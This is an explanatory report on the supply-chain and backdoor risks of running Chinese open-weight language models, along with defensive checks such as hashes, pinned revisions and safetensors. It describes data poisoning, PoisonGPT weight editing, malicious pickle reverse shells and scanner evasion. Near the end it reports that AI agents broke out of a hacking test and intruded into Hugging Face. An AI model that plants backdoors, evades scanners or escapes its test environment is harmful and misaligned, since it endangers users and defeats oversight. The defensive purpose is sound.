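# Security Risks and Restrictions When Running Chinese AI Model Weights in Western Research

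## What it means to run a Chinese model on your own computers

Chinese open-weight language models are text-generating AI systems that companies based in China train and publish as files for anyone to download. The best known come from Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai (GLM). Researchers outside China run them on their own computers because they are free, capable and open to modification. Some critics worry that users might expose data to a Chinese company, and others that someone may have trained hidden behaviour into the files. Policymakers in Washington have spent months arguing over whether to ban or restrict Chinese models, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

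*Weights*, or parameters, are the numbers in a model that training adjusts and that determine its output for a given input. *Open weights* are weights that anyone may download, use and modify. Many people reserve the term "open source", used strictly, for models whose developers also share the training data and code. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), points out that few developers do. *Chinese weights* are open weights first released by a developer based in China, regardless of where someone later runs them.

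### What is in the download

A model usually arrives as a folder from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and nearly all of the folder's size is weights. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has about 27 billion weights. At the common two bytes each, they take up about 54 gigabytes, which fits on one large server graphics card. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, an article in the Chinese state-run paper Global Times. At two bytes each, they take up more than five terabytes, which is too much for the hardware of most university groups.

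The weights come with several small files. The configuration records the number and width of the network's layers so that the software can put each weight in its place. The tokenizer is a table for splitting text into tokens, usually words or fragments of words, and giving each token a number. The chat template is a short script that formats a conversation before it reaches the model, marking where the user's turn and the reply start and adding any standing instructions. Some releases also include program code, usually because standard software does not yet support the network's design, and the user's computer runs that code when it loads the model.

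To produce an answer, the software applies the template, converts the text into token numbers and passes them through the layers, each of which multiplies its input by its weights. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights are only used as factors in these multiplications. Opening a network connection or sending a document requires program code, which a plain file of numbers does not contain. However, some older file formats for weights can include commands that run when the file is loaded.

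The folder normally doesn't include the training data or the training code, so nobody outside the company can check what the model learned from. About half of the leading models also come with no information on the hardware, according to Hugging Face's autumn report (2026), which the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix) summarised in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

The weights also come with a licence, and licence terms have loosened. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Alibaba limited two sizes of its 2024 Qwen 2.5 to research use, and that DeepSeek's V3 came with limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use. Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1, both from 2025, carry standard software licences (Apache 2.0 and MIT) that allow broad use, modification and redistribution. A government or an employer may still forbid uses that the developer's licence permits.

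### Why nobody can read the behaviour off the numbers

Even someone who has all of a model's files cannot tell how it will behave by reading them. In ordinary software, a reviewer can find a rule such as "if the date is 1 April, do this" in the source code. A model has no such line because training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, a little at a time until the outputs improve. Each behaviour generally depends on many weights that also contribute to other behaviours. Researchers can trace some behaviours to parts of a network, but they have no method that produces a complete list of what a model will do.

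Running the model shows how it responds to the inputs tested, but there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^10, or 10^50, possible prompts of just ten tokens.

That leaves room for a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular *trigger* is present. The trigger may be a word, a date, a topic or some wider context. For example, a model that helps people bake might give oven temperatures in Celsius but switch to Fahrenheit, without saying so, whenever a conversation mentions marzipan. A tester who tried a thousand recipes for bread and sponge cake would find nothing wrong.

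Under this definition, a backdoor must be hidden. A model that refuses to discuss some political subject is also reacting to a topic, but anyone who raises the subject sees the refusal. "Backdoor" also has an older meaning in computer security, a secret way into a machine for an outsider, and the two are easy to confuse. A backdoor in a model's weights changes what the model writes but gives nobody access to the computer. Any harm comes from what people or programs then do with the text.

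### Three situations that public debate runs together

"Using DeepSeek" can mean typing into the company's app, running its published weights on a university server, or buying a product that a Tokyo firm built from those weights. What data, if any, leave the user's institution depends on which of these it is.

**When someone uses the developer's own app or hosted service**, every question, pasted passage and uploaded file goes to the company's servers, because the model runs there. The company also receives account details and the user's network address. The same is true when a program calls the company's API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model on someone else's machines. What happens to the data afterwards depends on the company's policy and the law where it operates, and the user cannot check. The company can also change the model at any time. *Open Technical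 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that running the service also lets a developer find out who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its rules.

**Running the weights on an owned or rented machine.** On a computer that the research group owns, the model can run offline once it is downloaded, so no data has to leave. On a Western cloud, the prompts and documents go to the cloud company under its contract with the group, and the Chinese developer receives none of them. Some services, such as OpenRouter, pass requests on to many different hosts, so a request for a DeepSeek model may go to a Western host or to DeepSeek itself, depending on which hosts the user allows.

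Running a model on your own computers brings in whatever its training put into it. If the model only writes text that a person reads, a bad output is just bad text. But many groups now use models as *agents*, which can run code, send messages or change files through connected tools. An agent on a networked machine can send data out of the building, whoever trained it, so running the model locally no longer ensures that data stays inside.

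Nobody can recall a downloaded copy of a model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights. For research, this mostly favours local copies, since a group can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later. But any defect will also remain until the group replaces the file.

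**Some models from outside China are built on Chinese weights.** The Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, with part of the funding from a government programme. People who inspected the model's configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire. The Japanese lab Abeja used Qwen for another state-funded model, and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, also uses Qwen.

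American releases show the pattern as well. Most US open models with more than 100 billion parameters released from January to July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to a Hugging Face report that the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) covered in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Many of these adaptations were conversions that the chip maker AMD uploaded to suit its own hardware, not Chinese models that American companies were selling under new names.

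In this situation, the buyer's data go to the vendor. The Chinese developer gets them only if the vendor forwards requests to the developer's hosted service, and the buyer can ask whether it does. The buyer may never learn whose weights the vendor uses.

Even for groups that download models themselves, a large part of the supply consists of models that other people have altered and passed on. In its spring survey, Hugging Face (2026) reported that independent developers' share of downloads on its platform rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Much of what these developers do is adapt and redistribute other people's models, often through *quantisation*, which stores the weights at lower precision so that they take up less memory. Casper and colleagues argue that when a model passes through many hands, often in several countries, anyone along the way can introduce harmful behaviour, including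 backdoors, and it becomes harder to establish who is accountable.

### The model families and how widely people use them

Alibaba publishes Qwen in a full range of sizes, starting with models small enough to run on a laptop. DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, concentrates on a few large models. The release of its R1 model in January 2025 alarmed investors and caused the chip maker Nvidia to suffer the largest one-day stock market loss of any US company. DeepSeek's large models have a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which only part of the network processes each token. R1 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them at a time. Moonshot and Zhipu, also startups, each concentrate on one flagship model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, the same month Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B. These four companies are the most prominent, but Meinhardt and colleagues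 counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly, including Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and MiniMax.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Qwen alone accounted for 942 million. People also make *derivative models* from the tracked models by fine-tuning them (training them further on a smaller set of examples) or adapting them in other ways. Of the derivative models uploaded in February 2026, 70% started from Chinese weights.

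Downloads are a rough measure of use. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches the same small model each night adds to the total, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of staff counts once. This inflates the totals for small models most, and models under 10 billion weights make up about three quarters of the downloads. As a check, Lambert and Brand also looked at the text that OpenRouter's customers generate with open models, where the Chinese share rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. OpenRouter supplied figures only for the ten most used models each month, so the exact percentage is unreliable, but the trend is in the same direction as in the download data.

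Later headline figures warrant more caution. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's in 2026. But Lambert and Brand recorded 154 million Qwen downloads for February 2026. At that rate, six months would bring under a billion. The two counts probably cover different things, though downloads may have more than tripled over the spring.

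Counts of Qwen derivatives also vary. Alibaba claims over 300,000. Hugging Face counted 151,448 in August, as quoted by Constellation Research, and more than 170,000 by the end of November, according to 凤凰网. Hugging Face's count is safer to use, and it is still far higher than the August count of 82,506 for Google's models.

None of this shows how much of the use is Western, because download totals don't record where the downloaders are. Country figures are scarcer. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports a study by the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. The study found that 49.3% were based on Chinese models and 35.9% on American ones. The article appeared in China's state-run Global Times, which has an interest in the story, though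 the study is South Korean.

Researchers often prefer models they can download. In the latest editions of the three main machine-learning conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered papers that used only closed ones by three to one, according to 凤凰网's account of the Hugging Face report. The best open models reach a given score two to five months after the closed ones, and in some uses they cost about a tenth as much. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the top model. The gap was much wider on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

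In a typical case, a research group at a Western university wants to run Qwen3.8-27B on its own server, fine-tune it and study what changes inside the network, which it could not do through a closed company's API. The group's prompts would also stay on its premises. Before the group downloads the model, someone has to judge whether it is safe to run and whether the group is allowed to run it.

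## Who could have tampered with a model, and why they might

Most fears about Chinese weights concern the developer or the Chinese state, but other people can also change a model at some point between the collection of its training data and the display of its answer. A model can also misbehave without any tampering. A group deciding whether to run Qwen3.8-27B has to distinguish these cases, because detecting an altered copy doesn't reveal what Alibaba did during training.

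| Who | When | Access needed | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, for its own ends | During training | It already has full control | Commercial advantage, such as answers that favour its products |
| The developer, under a state order | During training | The same, plus an order that it obeys | Intelligence, or flaws in foreign software and research |
| An outsider who poisons training data | Before training | A way to publish text that the developer will collect | Hidden behaviour in a model that carries someone else's name |
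| A stranger who re-uploads an altered copy | After release | An account on a model-sharing site | Passwords, control of a computer, altered answers |
| A cloud host | Whenever the model answers | Control of the server | The customer's data, and the power to change single answers |
| Nobody (an ordinary defect) | During training | None | Nothing, though others may exploit the defect |

### Who has access, and at what moment

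A developer acting in its own interest has little to gain from a backdoor in a model that it gives away. It could steer customers more easily through its hosted service, where it can identify them and change the model daily. A state would have other aims, such as obtaining documents from a foreign laboratory. Tampering requires the same access in both cases, so an examiner who found a backdoor could not tell from the weights whether the company, an official or a single disloyal employee had wanted it there.

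Outsiders can tamper with a model through its training data. Developers collect much of their text from the open web, so an attacker can publish documents there in the hope that a developer will collect them. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, cites research by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in which as few as 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in a model with 13 billion weights. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would first have to get them past the developer's filters. Developers in different countries use much of the same web text, so a poisoned page could end up in the training data of an American model as easily as a Chinese one.

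Even if the developer's original is sound, a stranger can upload a tampered copy under a look-alike name. This takes less skill than planting a subtle backdoor, since code hidden in an older file format can steal passwords as soon as someone loads the model. By April 2025 the security firm Protect AI had flagged about 352,000 suspicious files on Hugging Face, according to Fedasiuk, though a scanner's flag does not establish intent.

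Customers of a cloud host see only the text it sends back. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that customers of Chinese APIs cannot verify that they are getting the advertised model, or that nobody altered its output on the server. Customers of Western hosts generally can't either, and rely on contracts and the courts instead. A hosted model would suit a spy far better than a published one, because a dishonest host could target a single customer for one afternoon and then put everything back, leaving no file for anyone to examine.

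Defects can also arise without anyone intending them. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. Remler, who regards Chinese AI as a serious threat to the United States, accepts that some of the political slant in these models may have emerged from the mix of training data without anyone engineering it. The coding flaws look like sabotage but could have a similar origin, because a model that has learned to treat certain subjects as problematic may also perform badly on anything related to them.

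### What Chinese law lets the state demand

The case that Beijing could order a developer to tamper with a model rests mainly on the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). In a machine translation, Article 7 provides that any organisation or citizen "shall support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work", and Article 14 that the intelligence agencies "may require relevant organs, organizations and citizens to provide necessary support, assistance and cooperation". A summary by China Justice Observer, a legal information site, also includes the Article 14 power. Article 10 allows the agencies to work at home and abroad, and under Article 28 obstructing them can lead to up to fifteen days' detention or criminal prosecution.

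Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, calls the law's new obligations ill-defined and open-ended. The law does not define "obstruction" or distinguish it from failing to help, so a company could not know in advance whether declining a request was an offence.

The law also limits the agencies. Article 8 requires them to respect human rights and the legitimate interests of organisations, Article 19 forbids them to exceed their powers, and Article 27 gives anyone the right to report or sue them. But Remler argues that China has no independent court where a company could enforce these limits against an intelligence agency, and that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political space to refuse the party.

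If he is right, the statute matters less than the political system around it. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* describes the law as codifying existing practice while adding some new principles. Officials could pressure companies before 2017, and would presumably still do so if the law were repealed.

More specific rules on *vulnerabilities*, flaws in a product that an attacker can exploit, took effect on 1 September 2021. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) reproduces them in translation. Under Article 7, a company that learns of a flaw in its network product must submit the details to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology "within 2 days". The report must cover the product, its version, the flaw's technical characteristics and the harm it could do. Article 9 forbids people who find flaws from giving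 undisclosed information about them to anyone overseas except the product's maker. A lawyers' guide, Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), still lists the two-day rule as current.

Security researchers worry less about the deadline than about where a report goes after it is submitted. According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), the industry ministry passes reports to the police ministry and to China's national computer emergency centre. The centre shares flaws with partner organisations, including the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence service. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (USCC, 2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, likewise concludes that the Ministry of State Security exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government. Direct evidence of the rules' effect is thinner. Microsoft reported that Chinese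 hacking groups were using more previously unknown flaws and called the rules the likely cause, but Cary and Del Rosso concede that Microsoft had less than a year of data.

In 2021 a researcher at Alibaba, the company behind Qwen, found a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging component used in much of the world's software, and reported it directly to the maintainers. Chinese regulators then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for failing to report the flaw to them. The company evidently did not put the state first in this case, and the state penalized it. But the dispute was about reporting a flaw in someone else's software, which is very different from a company planting one in its own product.

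It is also unclear whether the 2021 rules cover language models, since they apply to "network products (including hardware and software)" and do not mention AI. If officials do apply them to models, a developer that discovered an easy way to hijack its model would have to tell the government within two days, and the intelligence services might learn of the weakness before any foreign user did. According to Remler, separate rules on generative AI give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. A state with that much information could exploit accidental weaknesses and would have less reason to order deliberate ones.

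*China's Weaponization of Global Cyber Supply Chains*, from the think tank CSIS, gives the most sweeping interpretation: that China's security laws amount to an authority to "insert, preserve, and exploit cyber vulnerabilities" in private companies' products. The published wording supports only part of this. The duty to assist is broad enough to cover an order to insert a flaw, but no article mentions such an order, and the 2021 rules require companies to repair flaws promptly. Practice may be worse than the text, however, because Cary and Del Rosso cite earlier research by the firm Recorded Future with evidence that a database run by the Ministry of State Security held back serious flaws for use in hacking.

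All of this shows only that an order to alter a model is possible. Fedasiuk, who applies the intelligence law directly to AI companies, cites no instance of one.

### The argument over motive

A developer that planted a backdoor in open weights would risk later discovery in a way that a dishonest host would not, because the published file is a permanent record. Anyone who invents a better detection method in 2030 can apply it to every model released since 2023. A developer that only needs a result within two years may still accept that risk. According to Fedasiuk, backdoors are extraordinarily difficult to detect for security teams that don't know what they are looking for.

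The planter also cannot choose who downloads the model, cannot change the trigger afterwards, and, if a machine has no network connection, never learns whether the trigger worked there. A trigger such as an organisation's name or a type of document can overcome some of these limits by singling out the intended victims among millions of users. The planter still has to guess the right trigger before release and hope that the victims run that version.

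A Chinese developer caught planting a backdoor would lose a great deal. Washington considered punishing Moonshot after it released Kimi K3 in July 2026, even though no one had found a backdoor. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration was reportedly weighing trade restrictions, and the Treasury Secretary described sanctions as "on the table". A proven backdoor would make such measures very hard to oppose, and would probably damage every other Chinese developer too. China's intelligence law has already brought foreign scrutiny on Chinese companies in general, as *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) argues in The Cipher Brief, a former insiders' outlet.

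The Chinese state would also lose if tampering were discovered. Beijing can stop companies from publishing weights, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not see open distribution as an unacceptable risk. Remler argues that wide adoption of Chinese models brings the party influence and leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". If so, Beijing has a reason not to tamper with the models, since one confirmed case would put that influence and leverage at risk.

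Chinese intelligence also has other tools. Cary and Del Rosso found that 151 security companies supply the Ministry of State Security with at least 1,955 software vulnerabilities a year, at least 141 of them critical. An operator can use one of these against a chosen target right away. But software vulnerabilities soon stop working because companies patch them, while a backdoor in weights stays in every copy that people keep using. A backdoor is poorly suited to a planned operation but more useful to an attacker willing to wait.

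Tampering might still appeal to an attacker because it is deniable. A model that writes slightly insecure code for certain customers looks like a badly trained model, and CrowdStrike's result shows how hard it is to tell the difference. One trigger in a popular base model could also affect a huge number of users, and some derivative models may inherit it. Remler adds that code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor, so an attacker need not reach the final target directly.

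Backdoors may matter most in agents. When a person reads the model's output, a backdoor can only mislead them, but a backdoored agent could copy out files or credentials. The trigger might be in a web page or document the agent reads.

These advantages are hard to combine, though. A small rise in coding errors is deniable, but the planter can't count on any given error surviving review or turning up in software worth attacking. An instruction to send out passwords when a certain phrase appears would be far more useful, but nobody who found it would mistake it for an accident. The subtle version is therefore more plausible for a company with a reputation to protect. That also leaves honest developers open to suspicion, because they can't prove that a defect was accidental.

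A developer seems unlikely to find it worth the risk to plant a backdoor that targets a university group studying how a network changes under fine-tuning. This is less certain when the model runs as an agent with access to valuable systems. The arguments from reputation also don't apply to anonymous attackers. Someone who poisons web pages or uploads an altered Qwen model under a throwaway account loses nothing if the tampering is discovered, and Alibaba takes the blame.

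### What Huawei does and doesn't show

People who expect planted backdoors often point to Huawei, the Chinese telecom equipment maker that several Western governments have barred from their 5G networks. Remler says the US communications regulator and its counterparts in allied countries have found extensive evidence of technical backdoors, but doesn't describe a specific one.

Public findings were more modest. In February 2019 a British cyber-security official said there was no hard evidence that Huawei gathered intelligence, according to press reports collected on the University of Hong Kong page *National Intelligence Law (China)*. The British centre that inspected Huawei's code had found serious engineering defects, but British officials did not believe that state interference had caused them. In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Vodafone had found hidden access routes in Huawei equipment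 in Italy years earlier. Vodafone replied that the feature was a diagnostic function left over from development, and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access. Chinese law could compel Huawei to cooperate with the state, but claims that Huawei deliberately built in backdoors, or that Beijing used them, rested on evidence that governments did not publish.

Andrus Ansip, then a vice-president of the European Commission, attended the same meeting as the British official and drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that by the time Europe had proof of spying, it would be too late. His argument is strong for telephone networks, which depend on the supplier for updates and repairs over many years, so Beijing could order a change long after the customer had bought the equipment.

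An order that comes after the download has no effect on the copy a group already holds, so the group has to worry only about what happened before the release of each version it uses. Anyone who uses the developer's hosted service is much closer to the position of Huawei's customers.

### Which of these arguments apply to an American developer

Many of the possible actors have nothing to do with China. Jason Martin, a researcher at the security firm HiddenLayer, told the newsletter Gradient Flow that a model's country of origin gives its weights no special technical vulnerability. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* concludes that teams need the same checks for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma as for Qwen and DeepSeek. That conclusion holds for poisoned web pages, altered copies, dishonest hosts and accidental defects. It does not settle whether a state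 might have ordered tampering, because a technical comparison of today's files reveals little about who might have influenced them.

American law can also compel companies to help the government. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write software that would help unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order publicly, and the FBI withdrew after getting into the phone another way. A Chinese company could hardly have fought such an order in public, which is the best reason for treating the two countries differently. But American surveillance orders can also be secret, and for decades the CIA secretly co-owned the Swiss firm Crypto AG, which sold rigged cipher machines to foreign governments. The United States also competes with China for unpublished software flaws, as *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) describes, though reporting by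 American researchers and companies is voluntary.

Which government is the greater concern depends partly on the user's country. An American laboratory may reasonably fear orders from Beijing more than orders from Washington, while a group in Brazil or India might want assurances about both.

Choosing an American model doesn't remove every Chinese influence. The US company Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model from scratch but used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early stage of fine-tuning, according to *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. The US government's counter-intelligence centre (NCSC, 2023) warned that China's security laws may compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China to assist its intelligence services.

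## Checking that a downloaded model is the developer's own

A group that wants to run Qwen3.8-27B can check that its files are the ones Alibaba released. This rules out tampering by a third party, but not problems introduced during training. The group should follow the steps in order, because some types of file can take over a computer as soon as they are opened.

### Finding the right account

On Hugging Face, a model's full name combines the account name and the model name, as in zai-org/GLM-5.2 for Zhipu's model. Anyone can open an account under an unused name and copy the text of another page. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes people registering names that resemble or exactly match those of known organisations, so that users mistake their uploads for the organisations' own. The safest way to find the right account is through a link on the developer's own website.

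*PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin for the French company Mithril Security, was an early demonstration, in 2023, of how an altered model can be passed off as the developer's own. They changed the weights of GPT-J-6B, a model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They then uploaded it from an account called EleuterAI, without the "h". Their editing method, ROME, adjusts a small part of the network to change one fact about a subject while leaving most other answers the same.

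The altered model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1%. This is limited evidence that the edit was hard to notice, since such a benchmark is unlikely to detect a wrong answer about the moon. The fake page also carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI, according to a press account in the AI Incident Database, though it did not disclose the edit. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the two went public.

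HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a real attack. On 7 May 2026 the security firm found malicious code in a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

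HiddenLayer believes those numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the page, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns typical of automatically generated names. A page's popularity is therefore poor evidence that it is genuine, and the download count doesn't show how many people the attack reached.

HiddenLayer also found nearly the same malicious script in six repositories that another account, anthfu, had uploaded on 24 April. One was called DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two had names beginning with Qwen3.6-35B. The uploader used Chinese developers' names for these three to attract downloads, and nothing suggests that the developers were involved.

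### Fixing the exact version

A correct name can still lead to the wrong files if someone else has taken over the account name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, a study for the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, the name becomes available again. Whoever registers it can upload a model under the old full name, and any program that downloads the model by that name will receive the new owner's files.

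Suppose a small company moves its models to a buyer's Hugging Face account and then deletes its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working. If a stranger then registers the old name, the redirect stops and those programs start fetching the stranger's files without warning.

Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offered models from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. They registered abandoned names and uploaded models containing a *reverse shell*, a program that connects to a remote computer and lets someone there type commands. Deploying the models gave them control of the environment where each service ran its copy. On Google that environment was an isolated container with limited reach, while on Azure it had the permissions of the customer's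 deployment.

Two researchers found thousands of open-source projects that referred to model names anyone could claim, but they report no case of criminals claiming one. They told Google in February 2025, and it now scans daily for models whose owners' accounts no longer exist. Alibaba is unlikely to delete its Qwen account, so the danger is greater for a derivative model from a student or a failed start-up.

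The defence is to request a specific *revision*, meaning one exact version of the files. Hugging Face stores each model in a Git repository, which records every version and gives it an identifier calculated from its contents. A program that requests a model by name alone gets the latest version. If it also specifies the identifier, it gets either the same files every time or an error, because a new owner with different files cannot reproduce the identifier. Fixing the revision also protects a group if someone steals the developer's password and changes the genuine page, but not against a fault already in the chosen version. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend keeping a scanned copy on storage that the group controls.

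### Comparing hashes

The SHA-256 hash function turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same code. Hugging Face displays the SHA-256 code of each large file, and a group can calculate the code of its own copy with one command. The weights of a model as big as Qwen3.8-27B come in several files, and each needs checking. Comparing PoisonGPT's code with that of EleutherAI's original would have shown that the files differed, whatever PoisonGPT scored on a benchmark.

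The reference checksum has to come from the developer's official account. An impostor's page displays the checksum of the altered file, so a group that compares its download with that page will find a match. Many Chinese developers also publish on ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site. Checking the checksum there as well is better still, because an attacker would have had to alter the files on both sites for the checksums to agree.

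A digital signature would tie a file directly to a key that only the developer holds. Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, written for the security company Trend Micro, found that developers rarely sign models and that few systems enforce hash checks. Without signatures, the group relies on the hub to prevent unauthorized access to the developer's account and to keep the hub's own systems secure. In July 2026 an intruder got into part of Hugging Face's production systems and obtained several service credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, and the company verified that its published software packages were clean.

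### Refusing files that can run code

Python's *pickle* format stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can call other functions, including ones that start programs, so opening an untrusted pickle file means running a stranger's code. PyTorch, the library that most researchers use to train models, has traditionally saved weights this way, usually in files ending in .bin, .pt or .pth. Hugging Face developed *safetensors* as a replacement. A safetensors file lists the shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, and contains no code to execute.

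Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all publish their main models as safetensors, so a group loses little by refusing pickle files. An unfamiliar "DeepSeek" model that comes only as a pickle should arouse suspicion.

JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, from February 2024, reported about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful payloads. One of them, baller423/goober2, opened a reverse shell to an address in South Korea when loaded. The address belonged to KREOnet, a research network, which suggests that researchers may have made the file. The same payload soon appeared in other uploads with different addresses, and one upload's page warned people not to download it.

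JFrog then set up a decoy machine containing fake passwords and let it connect to the attacker's server. The attacker sent no commands, and the connection broke after a day. Most of the suspicious payloads JFrog saw on the hub were attempts by researchers or bug hunters to show that code could run, for instance by opening the calculator. But users reported one model from the same family as dangerous, which JFrog took as a sign that it had victims.

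Hugging Face scans pickle files and marks suspicious ones as unsafe, but JFrog found that people could still download them. The scanner also missed two models containing reverse shells, which the security firm ReversingLabs found in early 2025. The malicious instructions came at the start of each file, and the file broke off shortly afterwards. The scanner first checked whether a file was valid and stopped with an error if it wasn't. Python runs a pickle's instructions one at a time, so it ran the malicious ones before reaching the break.

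Those two files were also compressed in an unusual way, so PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of the technique. Hugging Face removed both within 24 hours of the report on 20 January and improved its scanner. A clean scan is still weak evidence that a file is safe, because the scanner worked from a list of known dangerous functions and other researchers had already found functions missing from it.

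Safetensors stops code from running when the file opens, but it does not protect against altered weights, so PoisonGPT would have worked just as well in that format. Verma and Patel also describe EvilModel, a 2021 demonstration in which researchers hid a malicious program in the least significant digits of a network's weights with little effect on the network's performance. The hidden program does nothing unless another program extracts and runs it.

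Converting a model from pickle to safetensors can introduce a new weakness. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article in *The Batch*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that HiddenLayer built a malicious PyTorch model and used it to compromise safetensors files. A group that finds only a pickle version of an old model should do any conversion on a machine it can wipe without losing anything important.

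### Reading the small files

Some models come with their own code. Transformers, the standard Python library for running language models, does not run this code unless the user turns on the trust_remote_code option. A group should leave this option off and use a version of the library that supports the model directly. If no such version exists yet, someone has to read the code at the group's pinned revision before turning the option on.

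The attackers behind the fake Privacy Filter got around this safeguard by asking people to run the code themselves. Their instructions matched OpenAI's except that they told users to run start.bat on Windows or loader.py on other systems. HiddenLayer found that the script printed fake training output and then called a function whose name suggested it verified a checksum. The function actually turned off the security checks on web connections, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window.

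After further downloads, the computer received a program that collected:

- saved browser passwords and login cookies
- Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets
- keys and settings for remote connections
- screenshots

It sent all this to the attackers' server. The attack worked only on Windows. On Linux or macOS, the command failed without a message. Most research servers run Linux, but many researchers' laptops run Windows and may store the passwords to those servers.

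This case also shows why comparing hashes is not enough for code. The attackers could change the command on the text-sharing site without touching the repository, so two people with identical copies of loader.py could receive different malware. A person reading the script would have been much more likely to spot the attack, since code that loads a model doesn't need to disguise a web address or start hidden Windows commands.

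The configuration file contains only settings, but a setting can direct the software to other files. JFrog cites a flaw in Transformers, CVE-2023-6730, through which a harmless-looking model could cause the software to load a second, malicious one.

Chat templates need the same attention. The software runs the template in every conversation, so an altered one could insert an extra instruction whenever a user mentions a certain word. A group that hashes only the weights would miss this, because those hashes would still match. Most templates are short enough to read in full, and a line-by-line comparison with the developer's version will show any change.

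In July 2026, an intruder got into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the hub's processing system. One was in a loader that ran code supplied with the data, and the other was in a template inside the dataset's configuration. The code then ran on Hugging Face's own machines. The intruder was an AI agent system, which the security company F5 Labs describes as OpenAI models that had broken out of a test of their hacking abilities.

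### Installing the official software

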